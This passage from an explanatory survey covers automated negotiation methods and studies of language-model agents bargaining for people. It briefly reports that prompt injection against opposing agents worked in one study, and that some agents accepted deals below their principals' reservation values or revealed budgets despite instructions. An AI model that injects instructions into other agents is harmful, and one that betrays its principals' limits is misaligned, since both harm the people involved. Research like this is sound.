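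| True weight | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The estimated weights are the frequencies in the fourth row, scaled to add up to 1 apart from rounding. The true weights come from the differences in points between B's better and worse options on each issue, which are 3, 6 and 3. A's agent correctly concludes that B cares most about the upkeep, so A should offer to pay for it in return for loading first.

A fourth offer could spoil the estimate. B's agent might next propose the 14–12 package, in which B loads first and pays for the yard and the firms split the areas. Each issue's most frequent option would then have appeared in three of the four offers, so the three weights would be equal. Counting also works only if the offers reflect B's wishes alone. If B's agent used the similarity rule, it would skip the second offer in the table for A's sake. An opponent may also repeat a demand just to mislead,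 as the 2026 Automated Negotiation League encouraged agents to do.

Bayesian updating uses the evidence more carefully. The agent starts with a list of possible opponents, usually called types, and a probability for each. After every offer, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made the offer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose A's agent thinks B is equally likely to care most about upkeep or about loading first. B then offers to load second if A pays for the yard. A's agent estimates that B would make such an offer 80% of the time if B cared most about upkeep, and 30% of the time if B cared most about loading first. Multiplying each estimate by the initial probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability that B cares most about upkeep rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. A second offer of the same kind would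 raise it to 88%.

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, agents that don't know each other's weights learn from refused offers. Each agent has a list of r possible types for its opponent and makes the offer with the highest expected utility, which is always designed for one particular type. If the opponent refuses, the agent can rule that type out. For example, if three types have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the opponent refuses the offer designed for the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The agents reach a deal by round 2r − 1 (round 5 for three types) or by the deadline, whichever comes first.

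Faratin and colleagues relied on similarity because they doubted that an agent could choose sensible starting probabilities when there is a vast number of packages and it may meet each opponent only once. They added that an agent can combine the two approaches, using similarity to make its first guesses and Bayes' rule to refine them during the talks.

### Issues that depend on one another

The search becomes harder if utilities are not additive. Suppose A runs fewer lorries once the firms have split the areas, so loading first rather than second is worth 2 points to A instead of 5. Assume also that A pays for the yard. If both firms serve everyone, the joint surplus is higher when A loads first (24 points against 22). If they split the areas, it is higher when B loads first (28 against 27). The agents can't tell who should load first until they know whether the firms will split the areas.

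A utility graph records which issues interact. Each issue is a point, and a line joins two issues if the choice on one changes the value of the options on the other. In the case above, a line would join depot priority and customer areas, and yard upkeep would stand alone. The agent keeps one table of values for each line. If ten issues with five options each form a chain, there are nine lines with 25 combinations each, so the agent needs only 225 numbers to calculate the value of any of the 9.8 million packages.

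A chain also makes the best package easy to find. For each option on the second issue, the agent finds the best option on the first, adds its value to the next table, and repeats this down the chain. This shortcut helps less as the number of lines grows. If every issue interacts with every other, the agent still needs only 45 tables, but it can no longer solve the issues one by one.

In constraint-based bidding, the agents describe whole regions of packages instead of single ones. A buyer might give 40 points to any package with a price of up to £50 and delivery within two weeks. A seller might give 35 points to any package with a price of at least £45 and an order of at least 100 units. Each agent searches its own preferences for such regions and sends the best ones to a mediator as bids. The mediator looks for bids that overlap. These two overlap on every package with a price between £45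 and £50, delivery within two weeks and an order of at least 100 units, and each of those packages is worth a combined 75 points.

The mediator has to compare every bid from one side with every bid from the other, which means a million comparisons if each side submits a thousand. If the agents submit fewer bids, they may leave out the ones that would have overlapped. The agents also have to reveal how much they value each region, and they can lie about it.

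Issues in different negotiations can also depend on one another. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a trip to the Tokyo Olympics, which bargains with one company over the flight and another over the hotel. Neither the flight nor the hotel is worth anything to the traveller without the other. If the agent treats the two negotiations as independent, it may do badly in both.

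### A mediator with a single text

Klein and colleagues tested a method in which a mediator writes a draft contract, changes one clause at random and asks both agents to vote on the new version. If both accept, it becomes the draft. Otherwise the mediator goes back to the last version that both accepted and tries a different change. The agents don't have to describe their preferences, because they only vote. Human mediators use a similar procedure, known as single-text negotiation.

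The simulated contracts had 100 clauses, each of which could be in or out, which makes about 10³⁰ possible contracts. An agent's utility was

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it is not. Hᵢⱼ is a random number between −1 and +1 that gives the value of having clauses i and j together. Each agent had its own table H, and the researchers drew new ones for every run.

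The simplest agents were hill-climbers, which accept a change to the draft only if it makes them better off. Two hill-climbers reached 98% of the highest possible joint utility on average when the clauses were independent, but only about 87% when the clauses interacted in pairs.

For example, suppose a supplier and a buyer would each lose 1 point from weekly deliveries if they had nowhere to store the goods, and 1 point from a shared warehouse if it stood empty. With both weekly deliveries and a warehouse, each would gain 5 points. Because the mediator changes one clause at a time, two hill-climbers would reject the deliveries and the warehouse separately and never reach a deal that includes both.

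An annealer sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse off. The name comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method inspired by the slow cooling of metal. The probability of accepting is

P = min(1, e^(−loss/T)),

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the talks. At T = 2, an annealer accepts a loss of 1 point 61% of the time, so two of them would let the weekly deliveries through in 37% of votes. They would then both welcome the warehouse. At T = 0.2, the chance that one of them accepts the same loss is below 1%, and by then an annealer behaves almost exactly like a hill-climber.

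The table gives an agent's own result, as a share of the best it could have achieved.

| Own strategy | Other agent hill-climbs | Other agent anneals |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climb | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Anneal | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Two annealers reach 98% of the maximum joint utility, compared with 86% for two hill-climbers. But a hill-climber paired with an annealer gets close to its own maximum utility. Early on, the annealer accepts nearly every change, so the hill-climber alone decides which ones survive, and the draft moves towards the hill-climber's best contract. Once the annealer has cooled enough to start rejecting changes, the hill-climber vetoes any move away from that contract.

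Hill-climbing is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does. An agent that hill-climbs gets 0.73 instead of 0.51 if the other agent also hill-climbs, and 0.99 instead of 0.84 if it doesn't. But if both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 0.73 when they could each have had 0.84. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Klein and colleagues first tried to protect the annealers. An annealer can recognise a hill-climber by how often it votes no, and then start hill-climbing too. But the difference in voting became clear only after several hundred proposals, and the first hundred had already determined 40 to 60% of the final joint utility. Starting at a low temperature prevented exploitation, but the deals were only slightly better than those of two hill-climbers.

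The revised protocol solved this by having the mediator take the risks, so the agents can remain hill-climbers. The mediator sometimes continues from a draft that they have rejected, but does so less often as time goes on. The agents also mark each vote as strong or weak, so that one side's strong yes can outweigh the other's weak no. When the agents voted truthfully, the protocol achieved about 99% of the maximum joint utility.

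An agent could now gain by marking all its votes as strong. To discourage this, the researchers added a parity rule. An agent gets a contested win when the mediator adopts a change that the agent supported and the other opposed. Neither agent may be more than three contested wins ahead. The table compares an agent's own result with and without the rule.

| Own votes | Other agent's votes | No parity rule | Parity rule |
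|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Exaggerated | Truthful | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Truthful | Exaggerated | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Exaggerated | Exaggerated | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Under the parity rule, an agent does best by being honest against either kind of opponent. An agent that exaggerates uses up its contested wins on changes that bring it little, while a truthful agent mostly wins when it has a lot to gain. The researchers found the same pattern when agents exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end. An agent built to get around the rule might still succeed.

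Annealers needed around 800 proposals to settle, compared with about 100 for hill-climbers, and each agent reveals information to the other side every time it votes. The usual advice to hold out works well enough if issues are independent, but Klein and colleagues conclude that good contracts with interdependent issues require early and frequent concessions. The contract clauses they tested interacted only in pairs, and they expected the search to be harder when three or more interact.

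### What private information rules out

Better search can't guarantee an efficient deal even on a single issue. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller of one item. Each knows privately what the item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. They showed that no set of rules can meet three conditions at once:

- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side expects to do worse than it would by staying away.
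- The budget balances, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays and nobody else puts in money.
- The outcome is always efficient, so the item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer.

The proof assumes that the two values are independent and that each can lie anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's. Suppose both ranges run from £0 to £100, with every value equally likely. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. The buyer has a reason to write less than the item is worth to them, and the seller has a reason to write more. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at £60 writes £48.33 and a seller who values it at £40 writes £51.67. They don't trade, and £20 of possible gain is lost.

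In this equilibrium, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value is at least £25 above the seller's. They still get 84% of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, budget-balanced rules can do better in this case.

Some pricing rules make honest reporting each side's best strategy. Under one such rule, the buyer pays the value that the seller reports and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports, so neither can improve their price by lying. But this buyer would pay £40 and this seller would receive £60, so someone else would have to provide the missing £20. If the organiser charged both sides a fee to cover it, some of them would stay away.

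The problem disappears if both sides know from the start that there is something to gain. If the buyer's value were certain to be above £50 and the seller's below it, a fixed price of £50 would always work. Both sides also know this in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, where dividing the pies is always better than no deal. Even there, agents that don't know each other's weights may need several rounds to agree, and the pies shrink while they negotiate.

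A negotiation over many issues can contain the same problem that a buyer and seller face, for instance when the parties agree on everything except the price. So no method can guarantee an efficient deal in every such negotiation without a subsidy or compulsion. Opponent modelling can narrow the range of values the other side might have, but this limit still applies as long as the two sides' ranges overlap.

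### Whose utilities the search improves

Every method so far looks for packages that are better for the parties who make offers or vote. The similarity rule compares a package with the opponent's last offer, and opponent models estimate the opponent's weights. Myerson and Satterthwaite's definition of efficiency covers only the buyer and the seller. If the item were a noisy machine, the definition would leave out neighbours who might be better off without the trade.

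The single-text procedure would settle the haulage case within a few votes. Suppose the first draft is the 12–12 package, in which A loads first and pays for the yard and both firms serve everyone. When the mediator proposes splitting the areas, both agents vote yes. This raises the draft to 15–15, and at least one agent will reject any further change to a single issue. Two hill-climbers would also end up with a split from any other starting point, because both gain from adding it and lose from removing it.

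Klein and colleagues note that their basic voting procedure works with any number of agents. The customers could therefore vote too, but the hauliers' mediator collects only two votes.

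## How well do language-model agents bargain for the people they represent?

Companies already let software negotiate with their suppliers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using Pactum's platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) adds that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. Alibaba's Accio negotiates prices with suppliers, and an agent called FishBargain haggles for private sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

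For the procurement systems, Liang and Xu mostly cite the vendors' own websites, which show that the products are in use but not how good the resulting contracts are. Independent evidence on skill comes from experiments, which usually test the language model without the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that commercial agents work with.

The experiments measure value created, which is the joint surplus of a deal, and value claimed, which is one party's share of that surplus. If two agents bargain over price alone, any deal they reach has the same joint surplus, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Only a negotiation over several issues can show whether agents find the trades that make both sides better off.

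### Do the agents find logrolling deals?

Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with two small language models from Meta's Llama family. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. In the basic version, one agent values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, while the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If each agent takes all the units of the type it values more, their combined value is 400 points. If they split A and B evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum.

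When the agents talked freely, their completed deals averaged 75% with one model and 76% with the other. In one transcript, an agent settled for 57 units of A and 43 of B, a deal that involved very little trading. The averages rose to 76% and 84% when the agents had to send formal offers and acceptances. These results suggest that the models mostly looked for an even split, but they don't prove that the agents halved everything, because the valuations varied between trials and each condition had only 30 trials.

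In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 160 simulated transactions in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents negotiated price together with terms such as delivery speed, returns or lease length. Each agent had access only to its own values. Before each message, it wrote a private estimate of the other side's limits and tactics, then sent the message with a complete contract attached.

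The price acts as a side payment in these tasks. Suppose an extra month on a lease is worth £40 to the landlord and costs the tenant £15 in lost flexibility. The longest lease on offer has the highest joint surplus, and the landlord can compensate the tenant by lowering the rent. Agents that compromise on a medium lease lose £25 of joint surplus for every month they leave off.

The agents nearly always agreed, with only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But the average deal produced only 57% of the maximum joint surplus with the weakest model, InternVL3-38B, and 67% with the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of the maximum in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, although many of Claude's near-maximum deals were lopsided. No model reached a deal that was both close to the maximum and fairly balanced more than 8.9%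 of the time.

Gemini's headline score in Liu and colleagues' study looks worse than this, at 42.3 out of 100. Agents earn 20 points for reaching a valid deal and up to 80 for a normalised Nash product, and lose about 1% for every extra round. Two agents that immediately agreed on a deal worth two-thirds of the possible surplus and split it equally would score only about 56.

In tasks with several buyers and sellers, some of the missing surplus may also come from choosing the wrong partner rather than from failing to logroll, because the maximum is what the best-matched pair could have achieved. But even with one buyer and one seller, Gemini scored only 47.3, GPT-5.4 36.8 and Claude 35.3. Removing the private notes about the other side lowered the score of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets.

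Current agents find some trades between issues but miss many others. Earlier models had more basic problems. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which models negotiating over several issues often accepted dominated offers (ones worse than an available alternative) and did not pursue their goals consistently. The newest full-size models in the experiments described here are Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

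### Compared with people and a purpose-built program

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, and then gave the same starting positions to language models. Each player has ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player privately values the other colours at between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain by trading blue for green. This works like logrolling, with colours in place of issues. Players propose one trade at a time and don't talk, and the game ends after nine proposals.

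The researchers also wrote a Bayesian program for the game. It updates its estimates of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Share of the best possible joint surplus |
|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, using different strategies. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models sometimes offered up to five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. Because the models gave away chips early, they often couldn't make better trades later. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it offered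 and was often refused, yet its groups created the most value.

Each group contained only one kind of player, so a model's generous trades benefited other copies of the same model. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit this generosity, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The researchers also tried two newer, smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

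Liang and Xu set a problem for which theory gives the best achievable result. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment:

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

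Adding the two profits cancels the payment, so the joint surplus depends only on the quantity. With these prices, the surplus is highest when the buyer orders about the average demand. But a buyer who expects high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs after every move. If the seller starts, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which ends the negotiation in round 2.

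The full study has 9,840 negotiations, and the table covers 2,160 in which each of nine models bargained against itself.

| Models | Share of the best joint surplus | Rounds | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
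| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | – |

The prompts also told the agents that profits shrink with every round, at rates that varied between trials. After this deduction, the models kept 66.2% of the best joint surplus on average, while the equilibrium strategies kept 96.4%. Because a round between two programs takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a firm would lose.

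These results look much better than those of Liu and colleagues, but the task was easier in one respect. The agents knew all the costs and prices, and only the level of demand was secret, so they didn't have to work out which of several issues mattered more to the other side. The experiment shows that strong models can settle on a good quantity, but it doesn't show that they can logroll.

### Who gets the larger share?

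In Liang and Xu's experiment, a model that was good at creating joint value was not necessarily good at claiming it. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 98.7% of the maximum joint surplus when they bargained with each other. But as a seller against the strongest models from Google and OpenAI, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer against the strongest models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and 48% as a seller. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share was 70% with Qwen models, 50% with Google's models and 40% with OpenAI's.

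In a comparison of two models from the same company as buyers, the stronger one did claim a larger share. When Liang and Xu kept GPT-5.2 as the seller but replaced the GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

The prompt made an even bigger difference. The costs of delay it stated explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental conditions produced. A firm can freely tell its agent to act patiently even when the firm is in a hurry. However, both agents in the experiment knew each other's costs of delay. An opponent that can't read the prompt would have to infer the agent's patience from its offers, so the effect might be smaller.

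Vaccaro and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the instructions. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. One scenario covered only the price of a chair, while the other two, a tenancy and a job offer, covered several issues and so allowed logrolling (trading concessions on one issue for gains on another). They used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs.

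In the scenarios with several issues, warm agents created and claimed more value on average because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on value created, so there is no sign that it helped agents find better trades. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

The winning entry combined conventional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to language models. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that prompt injection, which hides instructions to the opposing model in an ordinary message, could be effective. Negotiation theory written for people has no equivalent tactic. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, a buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the text, such as a right to refunds for a hundred years. Sellers running on GPT-5.4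 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused these offers.

### Haggling over price alone

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over consumer products in every combination of buyer and seller. The models were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers collected 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and used 50 in the main test. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. All these models have newer generations, which the study did not include.

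The model o3 was the best bargainer as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 was the worst. The choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer did. The average discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when the seller was GPT-3.5, and by 14.9 points between sellers when the buyer was GPT-3.5.

The researchers measured the gap in money by comparing 39 cases in which every pair they examined reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to a weaker model, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have paid as the buyer. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, the seller received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 would have received as the seller. Houses dominate these figures, with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so a 2% gap is nearly $30,000.

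Anthropic's Project Deal tested a similar gap with real belongings in an office market, where Claude agents traded for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, partly about how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Most of the bargaining concerned the price of single items, so the project provides little evidence about logrolling.

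Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, but didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four.

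| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 is about a fifth of the price of a typical purchase. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The price estimates depend on which deals took place, so they may overstate the difference in haggling skill if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners.

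The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. The sample is too small to rule out that some of them noticed a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that people can lose money to a better agent and feel fairly treated.

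Some employees had asked their agents to drive a hard bargain. This had no significant effect on whether their items sold or how much they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interviews. By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues' dominant agents gained from their style. This may be because the competitors in that study wrote and refined whole prompts for GPT-4o-mini, whereas Anthropic's employees expressed a wish in a short interview.

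Anthropic ran this trial with its own models and staff volunteers, who had little reason to be ruthless with colleagues. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but participants were generally satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### Deals an agent should have refused

A principal can usually tolerate an agent that misses the best deal, but accepting a deal below the reservation value is worse. In Liang and Xu's weakest group, one side lost money in 19.2% of contracts, although the prompt had told both agents to refuse such terms. A simple program that calculates the profit before anyone signs could prevent this.

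Zhu and colleagues found similar errors when they gave agents strict limits.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

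The best bargainer, o3, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. The violations occurred when the budget was tight. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed and at least one agent had to walk away. Some weaker buyers kept asking for a discount until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

Giving a buyer agent a larger budget could also lead it to pay more. Buyers with more money to spend accepted offers sooner, and their average discount was up to 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with little. Some paid more than the retail price. Typically, the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to do so unnecessarily, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure.

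### Five parties and a saboteur

In negotiations with more parties, an agent also has to judge whose refusals to take seriously. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible packages. A proposal passed if four of the five agreed within 15 rounds. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The other four could always have outvoted it, because every game had a package that met all their reservation values. The same five parties played 20 different games in a row.

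| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Share of those deals below an agent's reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

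Models "with reasoning" work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed in nearly every game, but in about two-thirds of its deals it accepted less for a party than that party would have had with no deal. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a sign that a model represents people poorly.

Sarker and colleagues then had the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game and carry the scores into the next. In one version, a formula used the agents' counts of good and bad behaviour to calculate a score, which started at 0.5 and rose with every favourable observation. The formula gave observations less weight as they aged. By the fifth game in the main setting, Grok and Gemini gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments.

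When agents scored how much they trusted the other parties, the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. They helped when the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. In games with one hard bargainer among the four honest parties, Grok's rate rose from 45.5% without scores to as much as 68.5% with both scores and instructions. To check whether the instructions had simply produced better scores, the researchers added them after Grok had already formed its scores. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had calculated trust. Made-up scores with the same instructions gave no reliable improvement over having no scores, so the agents needed both real scores and instructions.

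Gemini usually identified the saboteur too, but the instructions did little to improve its results. The agents' reasoning shows some of what went wrong. Some trusted the proposer but held out for a better package. One of these turned down 77 points in the hope of getting 92. Others gave up too soon. One voted against a package in the last round because it expected two other parties to refuse as well, but one of those two accepted, and the talks ended without a deal.

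## When does the best deal for both sides harm outsiders?

The hauliers' customers lose out under every search method described so far, because whenever a package has both firms serving everyone, both firms would gain by splitting the areas instead. The size of the customers' loss doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if they lost 1,200 instead of 12.

Suppose a term changes the parties' joint surplus by g and outsiders' gains by e, which is negative if the term harms them. The parties want the term whenever g > 0, but the term raises total surplus only if g + e > 0. The table applies both tests to the split and to three other invented terms.

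| Term | Parties (g) | Outsiders (e) | Total | Do the parties want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the areas | +6 | −12 | −6 | Yes |
| Share half-empty lorries, which cuts traffic | +4 | +3 | +7 | Yes |
| Stop loading at night | −2 | +5 | +3 | No |
| Burn old tyres in the yard | −1 | −8 | −9 | No |

The firms' interests happen to match everyone's on the shared lorries and the tyres. But the firms split the areas even though this lowers total surplus, and they keep loading at night even though stopping would raise it.

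Because g is a sum, one party may even lose from the harmful term. If the split gave A 8 points and took 2 from B, B would refuse it unless offered something in return. But A could give B 5 points' worth of cash or favours on another issue, and both would gain 3. Side payments and logrolling widen the range of terms that two parties can agree on, both harmful and harmless.

Poor negotiators therefore sometimes spare outsiders by accident. The agents in Liu and colleagues' simulated markets, for instance, missed a large part of the joint surplus. When some of the available surplus comes from harming outsiders, better agents will probably find more of that too.

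### A contract that makes a newcomer pay

In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a buyer and a seller can profit at the expense of a firm that has not yet entered the market. The buyer and seller sign a contract with only two terms, a price and the damages the buyer pays for buying from another seller. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give a numerical example.

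A buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The established seller, or incumbent, can make it for 1/2. A rival may enter later, and its cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 1/2 enters and charges 1/2, the lowest price the incumbent could match, so the buyer gains 1/2. A rival with a higher cost stays out, and the incumbent charges 1, so the buyer gains nothing. The two cases are equally likely, so the buyer and the incumbent each expect to gain 1/4.

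Now suppose the buyer and seller sign a contract before the rival appears. Under the contract, the buyer pays the seller 3/4 for the good, or damages of 1/2 if it buys from someone else. The rival can attract the buyer only by charging 1/4 or less, because 1/4 plus the damages comes to 3/4. The rival therefore enters only if its cost is below 1/4.

| Expected gain | No contract | Contract | Change |
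|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 8/32 | 8/32 | 0 |
| Incumbent | 8/32 | 10/32 | +2/32 |
| **Joint surplus** | 16/32 | 18/32 | +2/32 |
| Rival | 4/32 | 1/32 | −3/32 |
| **Total surplus** | 20/32 | 19/32 | −1/32 |

The chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The joint surplus of the buyer and the incumbent rises from 1/2 to 9/16, while the rival loses 3/32. Two-thirds of the rival's loss goes to the incumbent. No one receives the rest, because a rival with a cost between 1/4 and 1/2 now stays out and the incumbent makes the good at a higher cost.

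A little algebra explains why the parties pick these damages. Let x be the price minus the damages, which is the most a rival can charge. With probability x a rival enters, and the pair gets for x a good that would have cost the incumbent 1/2 to make. So

joint surplus = 1/2 + x(1/2 − x),

which is highest at x = 1/4. Total surplus is 1/2 + x/2 − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. At a price of 3/4, that would mean damages of 1/4, exactly the profit the incumbent loses when the buyer leaves. The parties set damages at twice that amount.

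A tougher agent for the buyer would not help the rival. It might bring the price down to 23/32 and the damages down to 15/32, so that the buyer and the incumbent gain 1/32 each. The price minus the damages would still be 1/4, so the same rivals would stay out.

Renegotiation might help. Suppose a rival with a cost of 0.40 appears. If the incumbent cuts the damages to 0.30, the rival can charge 0.45 and the buyer still pays a total of 0.75. The incumbent gets 0.30 instead of the 0.25 it would have earned by delivering, and the rival makes 0.05. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that Aghion and Bolton's result no longer holds when only renegotiation is added to the model. But when they also added investment, the parties again set damages higher than is good for society. Damages clauses can also protect a seller that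 has invested in serving one particular customer, so the presence of a clause is weak evidence of harm, and the size of the damages compared with the seller's real loss is more informative.

### When each contract harms the parties to the next

A firm can be a party to one contract and an outsider to another. Exclusive dealing, in which a buyer promises to buy from only one seller, is the standard example.

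Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, summarise an older argument that an incumbent monopolist cannot profit from buying such promises. Suppose competition from a newcomer would be worth 10 to each buyer, and keeping the newcomer out is worth 7 per buyer to the incumbent. The buyer's loss is larger because the buyer also buys less at a monopoly price. A single buyer would want at least 10 to sign, but the incumbent would pay at most 7.

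*Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) explains that this argument assumes each buyer's orders alone are enough to bring the newcomer into the market. Suppose instead that there are three buyers and the newcomer needs two of them to cover its costs. The incumbent then only has to sign two. It can pay those two 10 each and collect 7 from each of the three, for a profit of 1. The third buyer loses 10 and gets no payment.

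Rasmusen and colleagues showed in 1991 that exclusion can be even cheaper, because buyers may sign for almost nothing if each expects the others to sign anyway. Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that an incumbent can succeed without this coordination failure by dividing the buyers. If it approaches the three buyers one at a time, the first signs for a token sum because refusing is pointless when the incumbent could still afford to pay the other two a total of 20. The second does the same because the incumbent could pay the third 10. The incumbent ends up with nearly 21, and the buyers lose nearly 30 between them.

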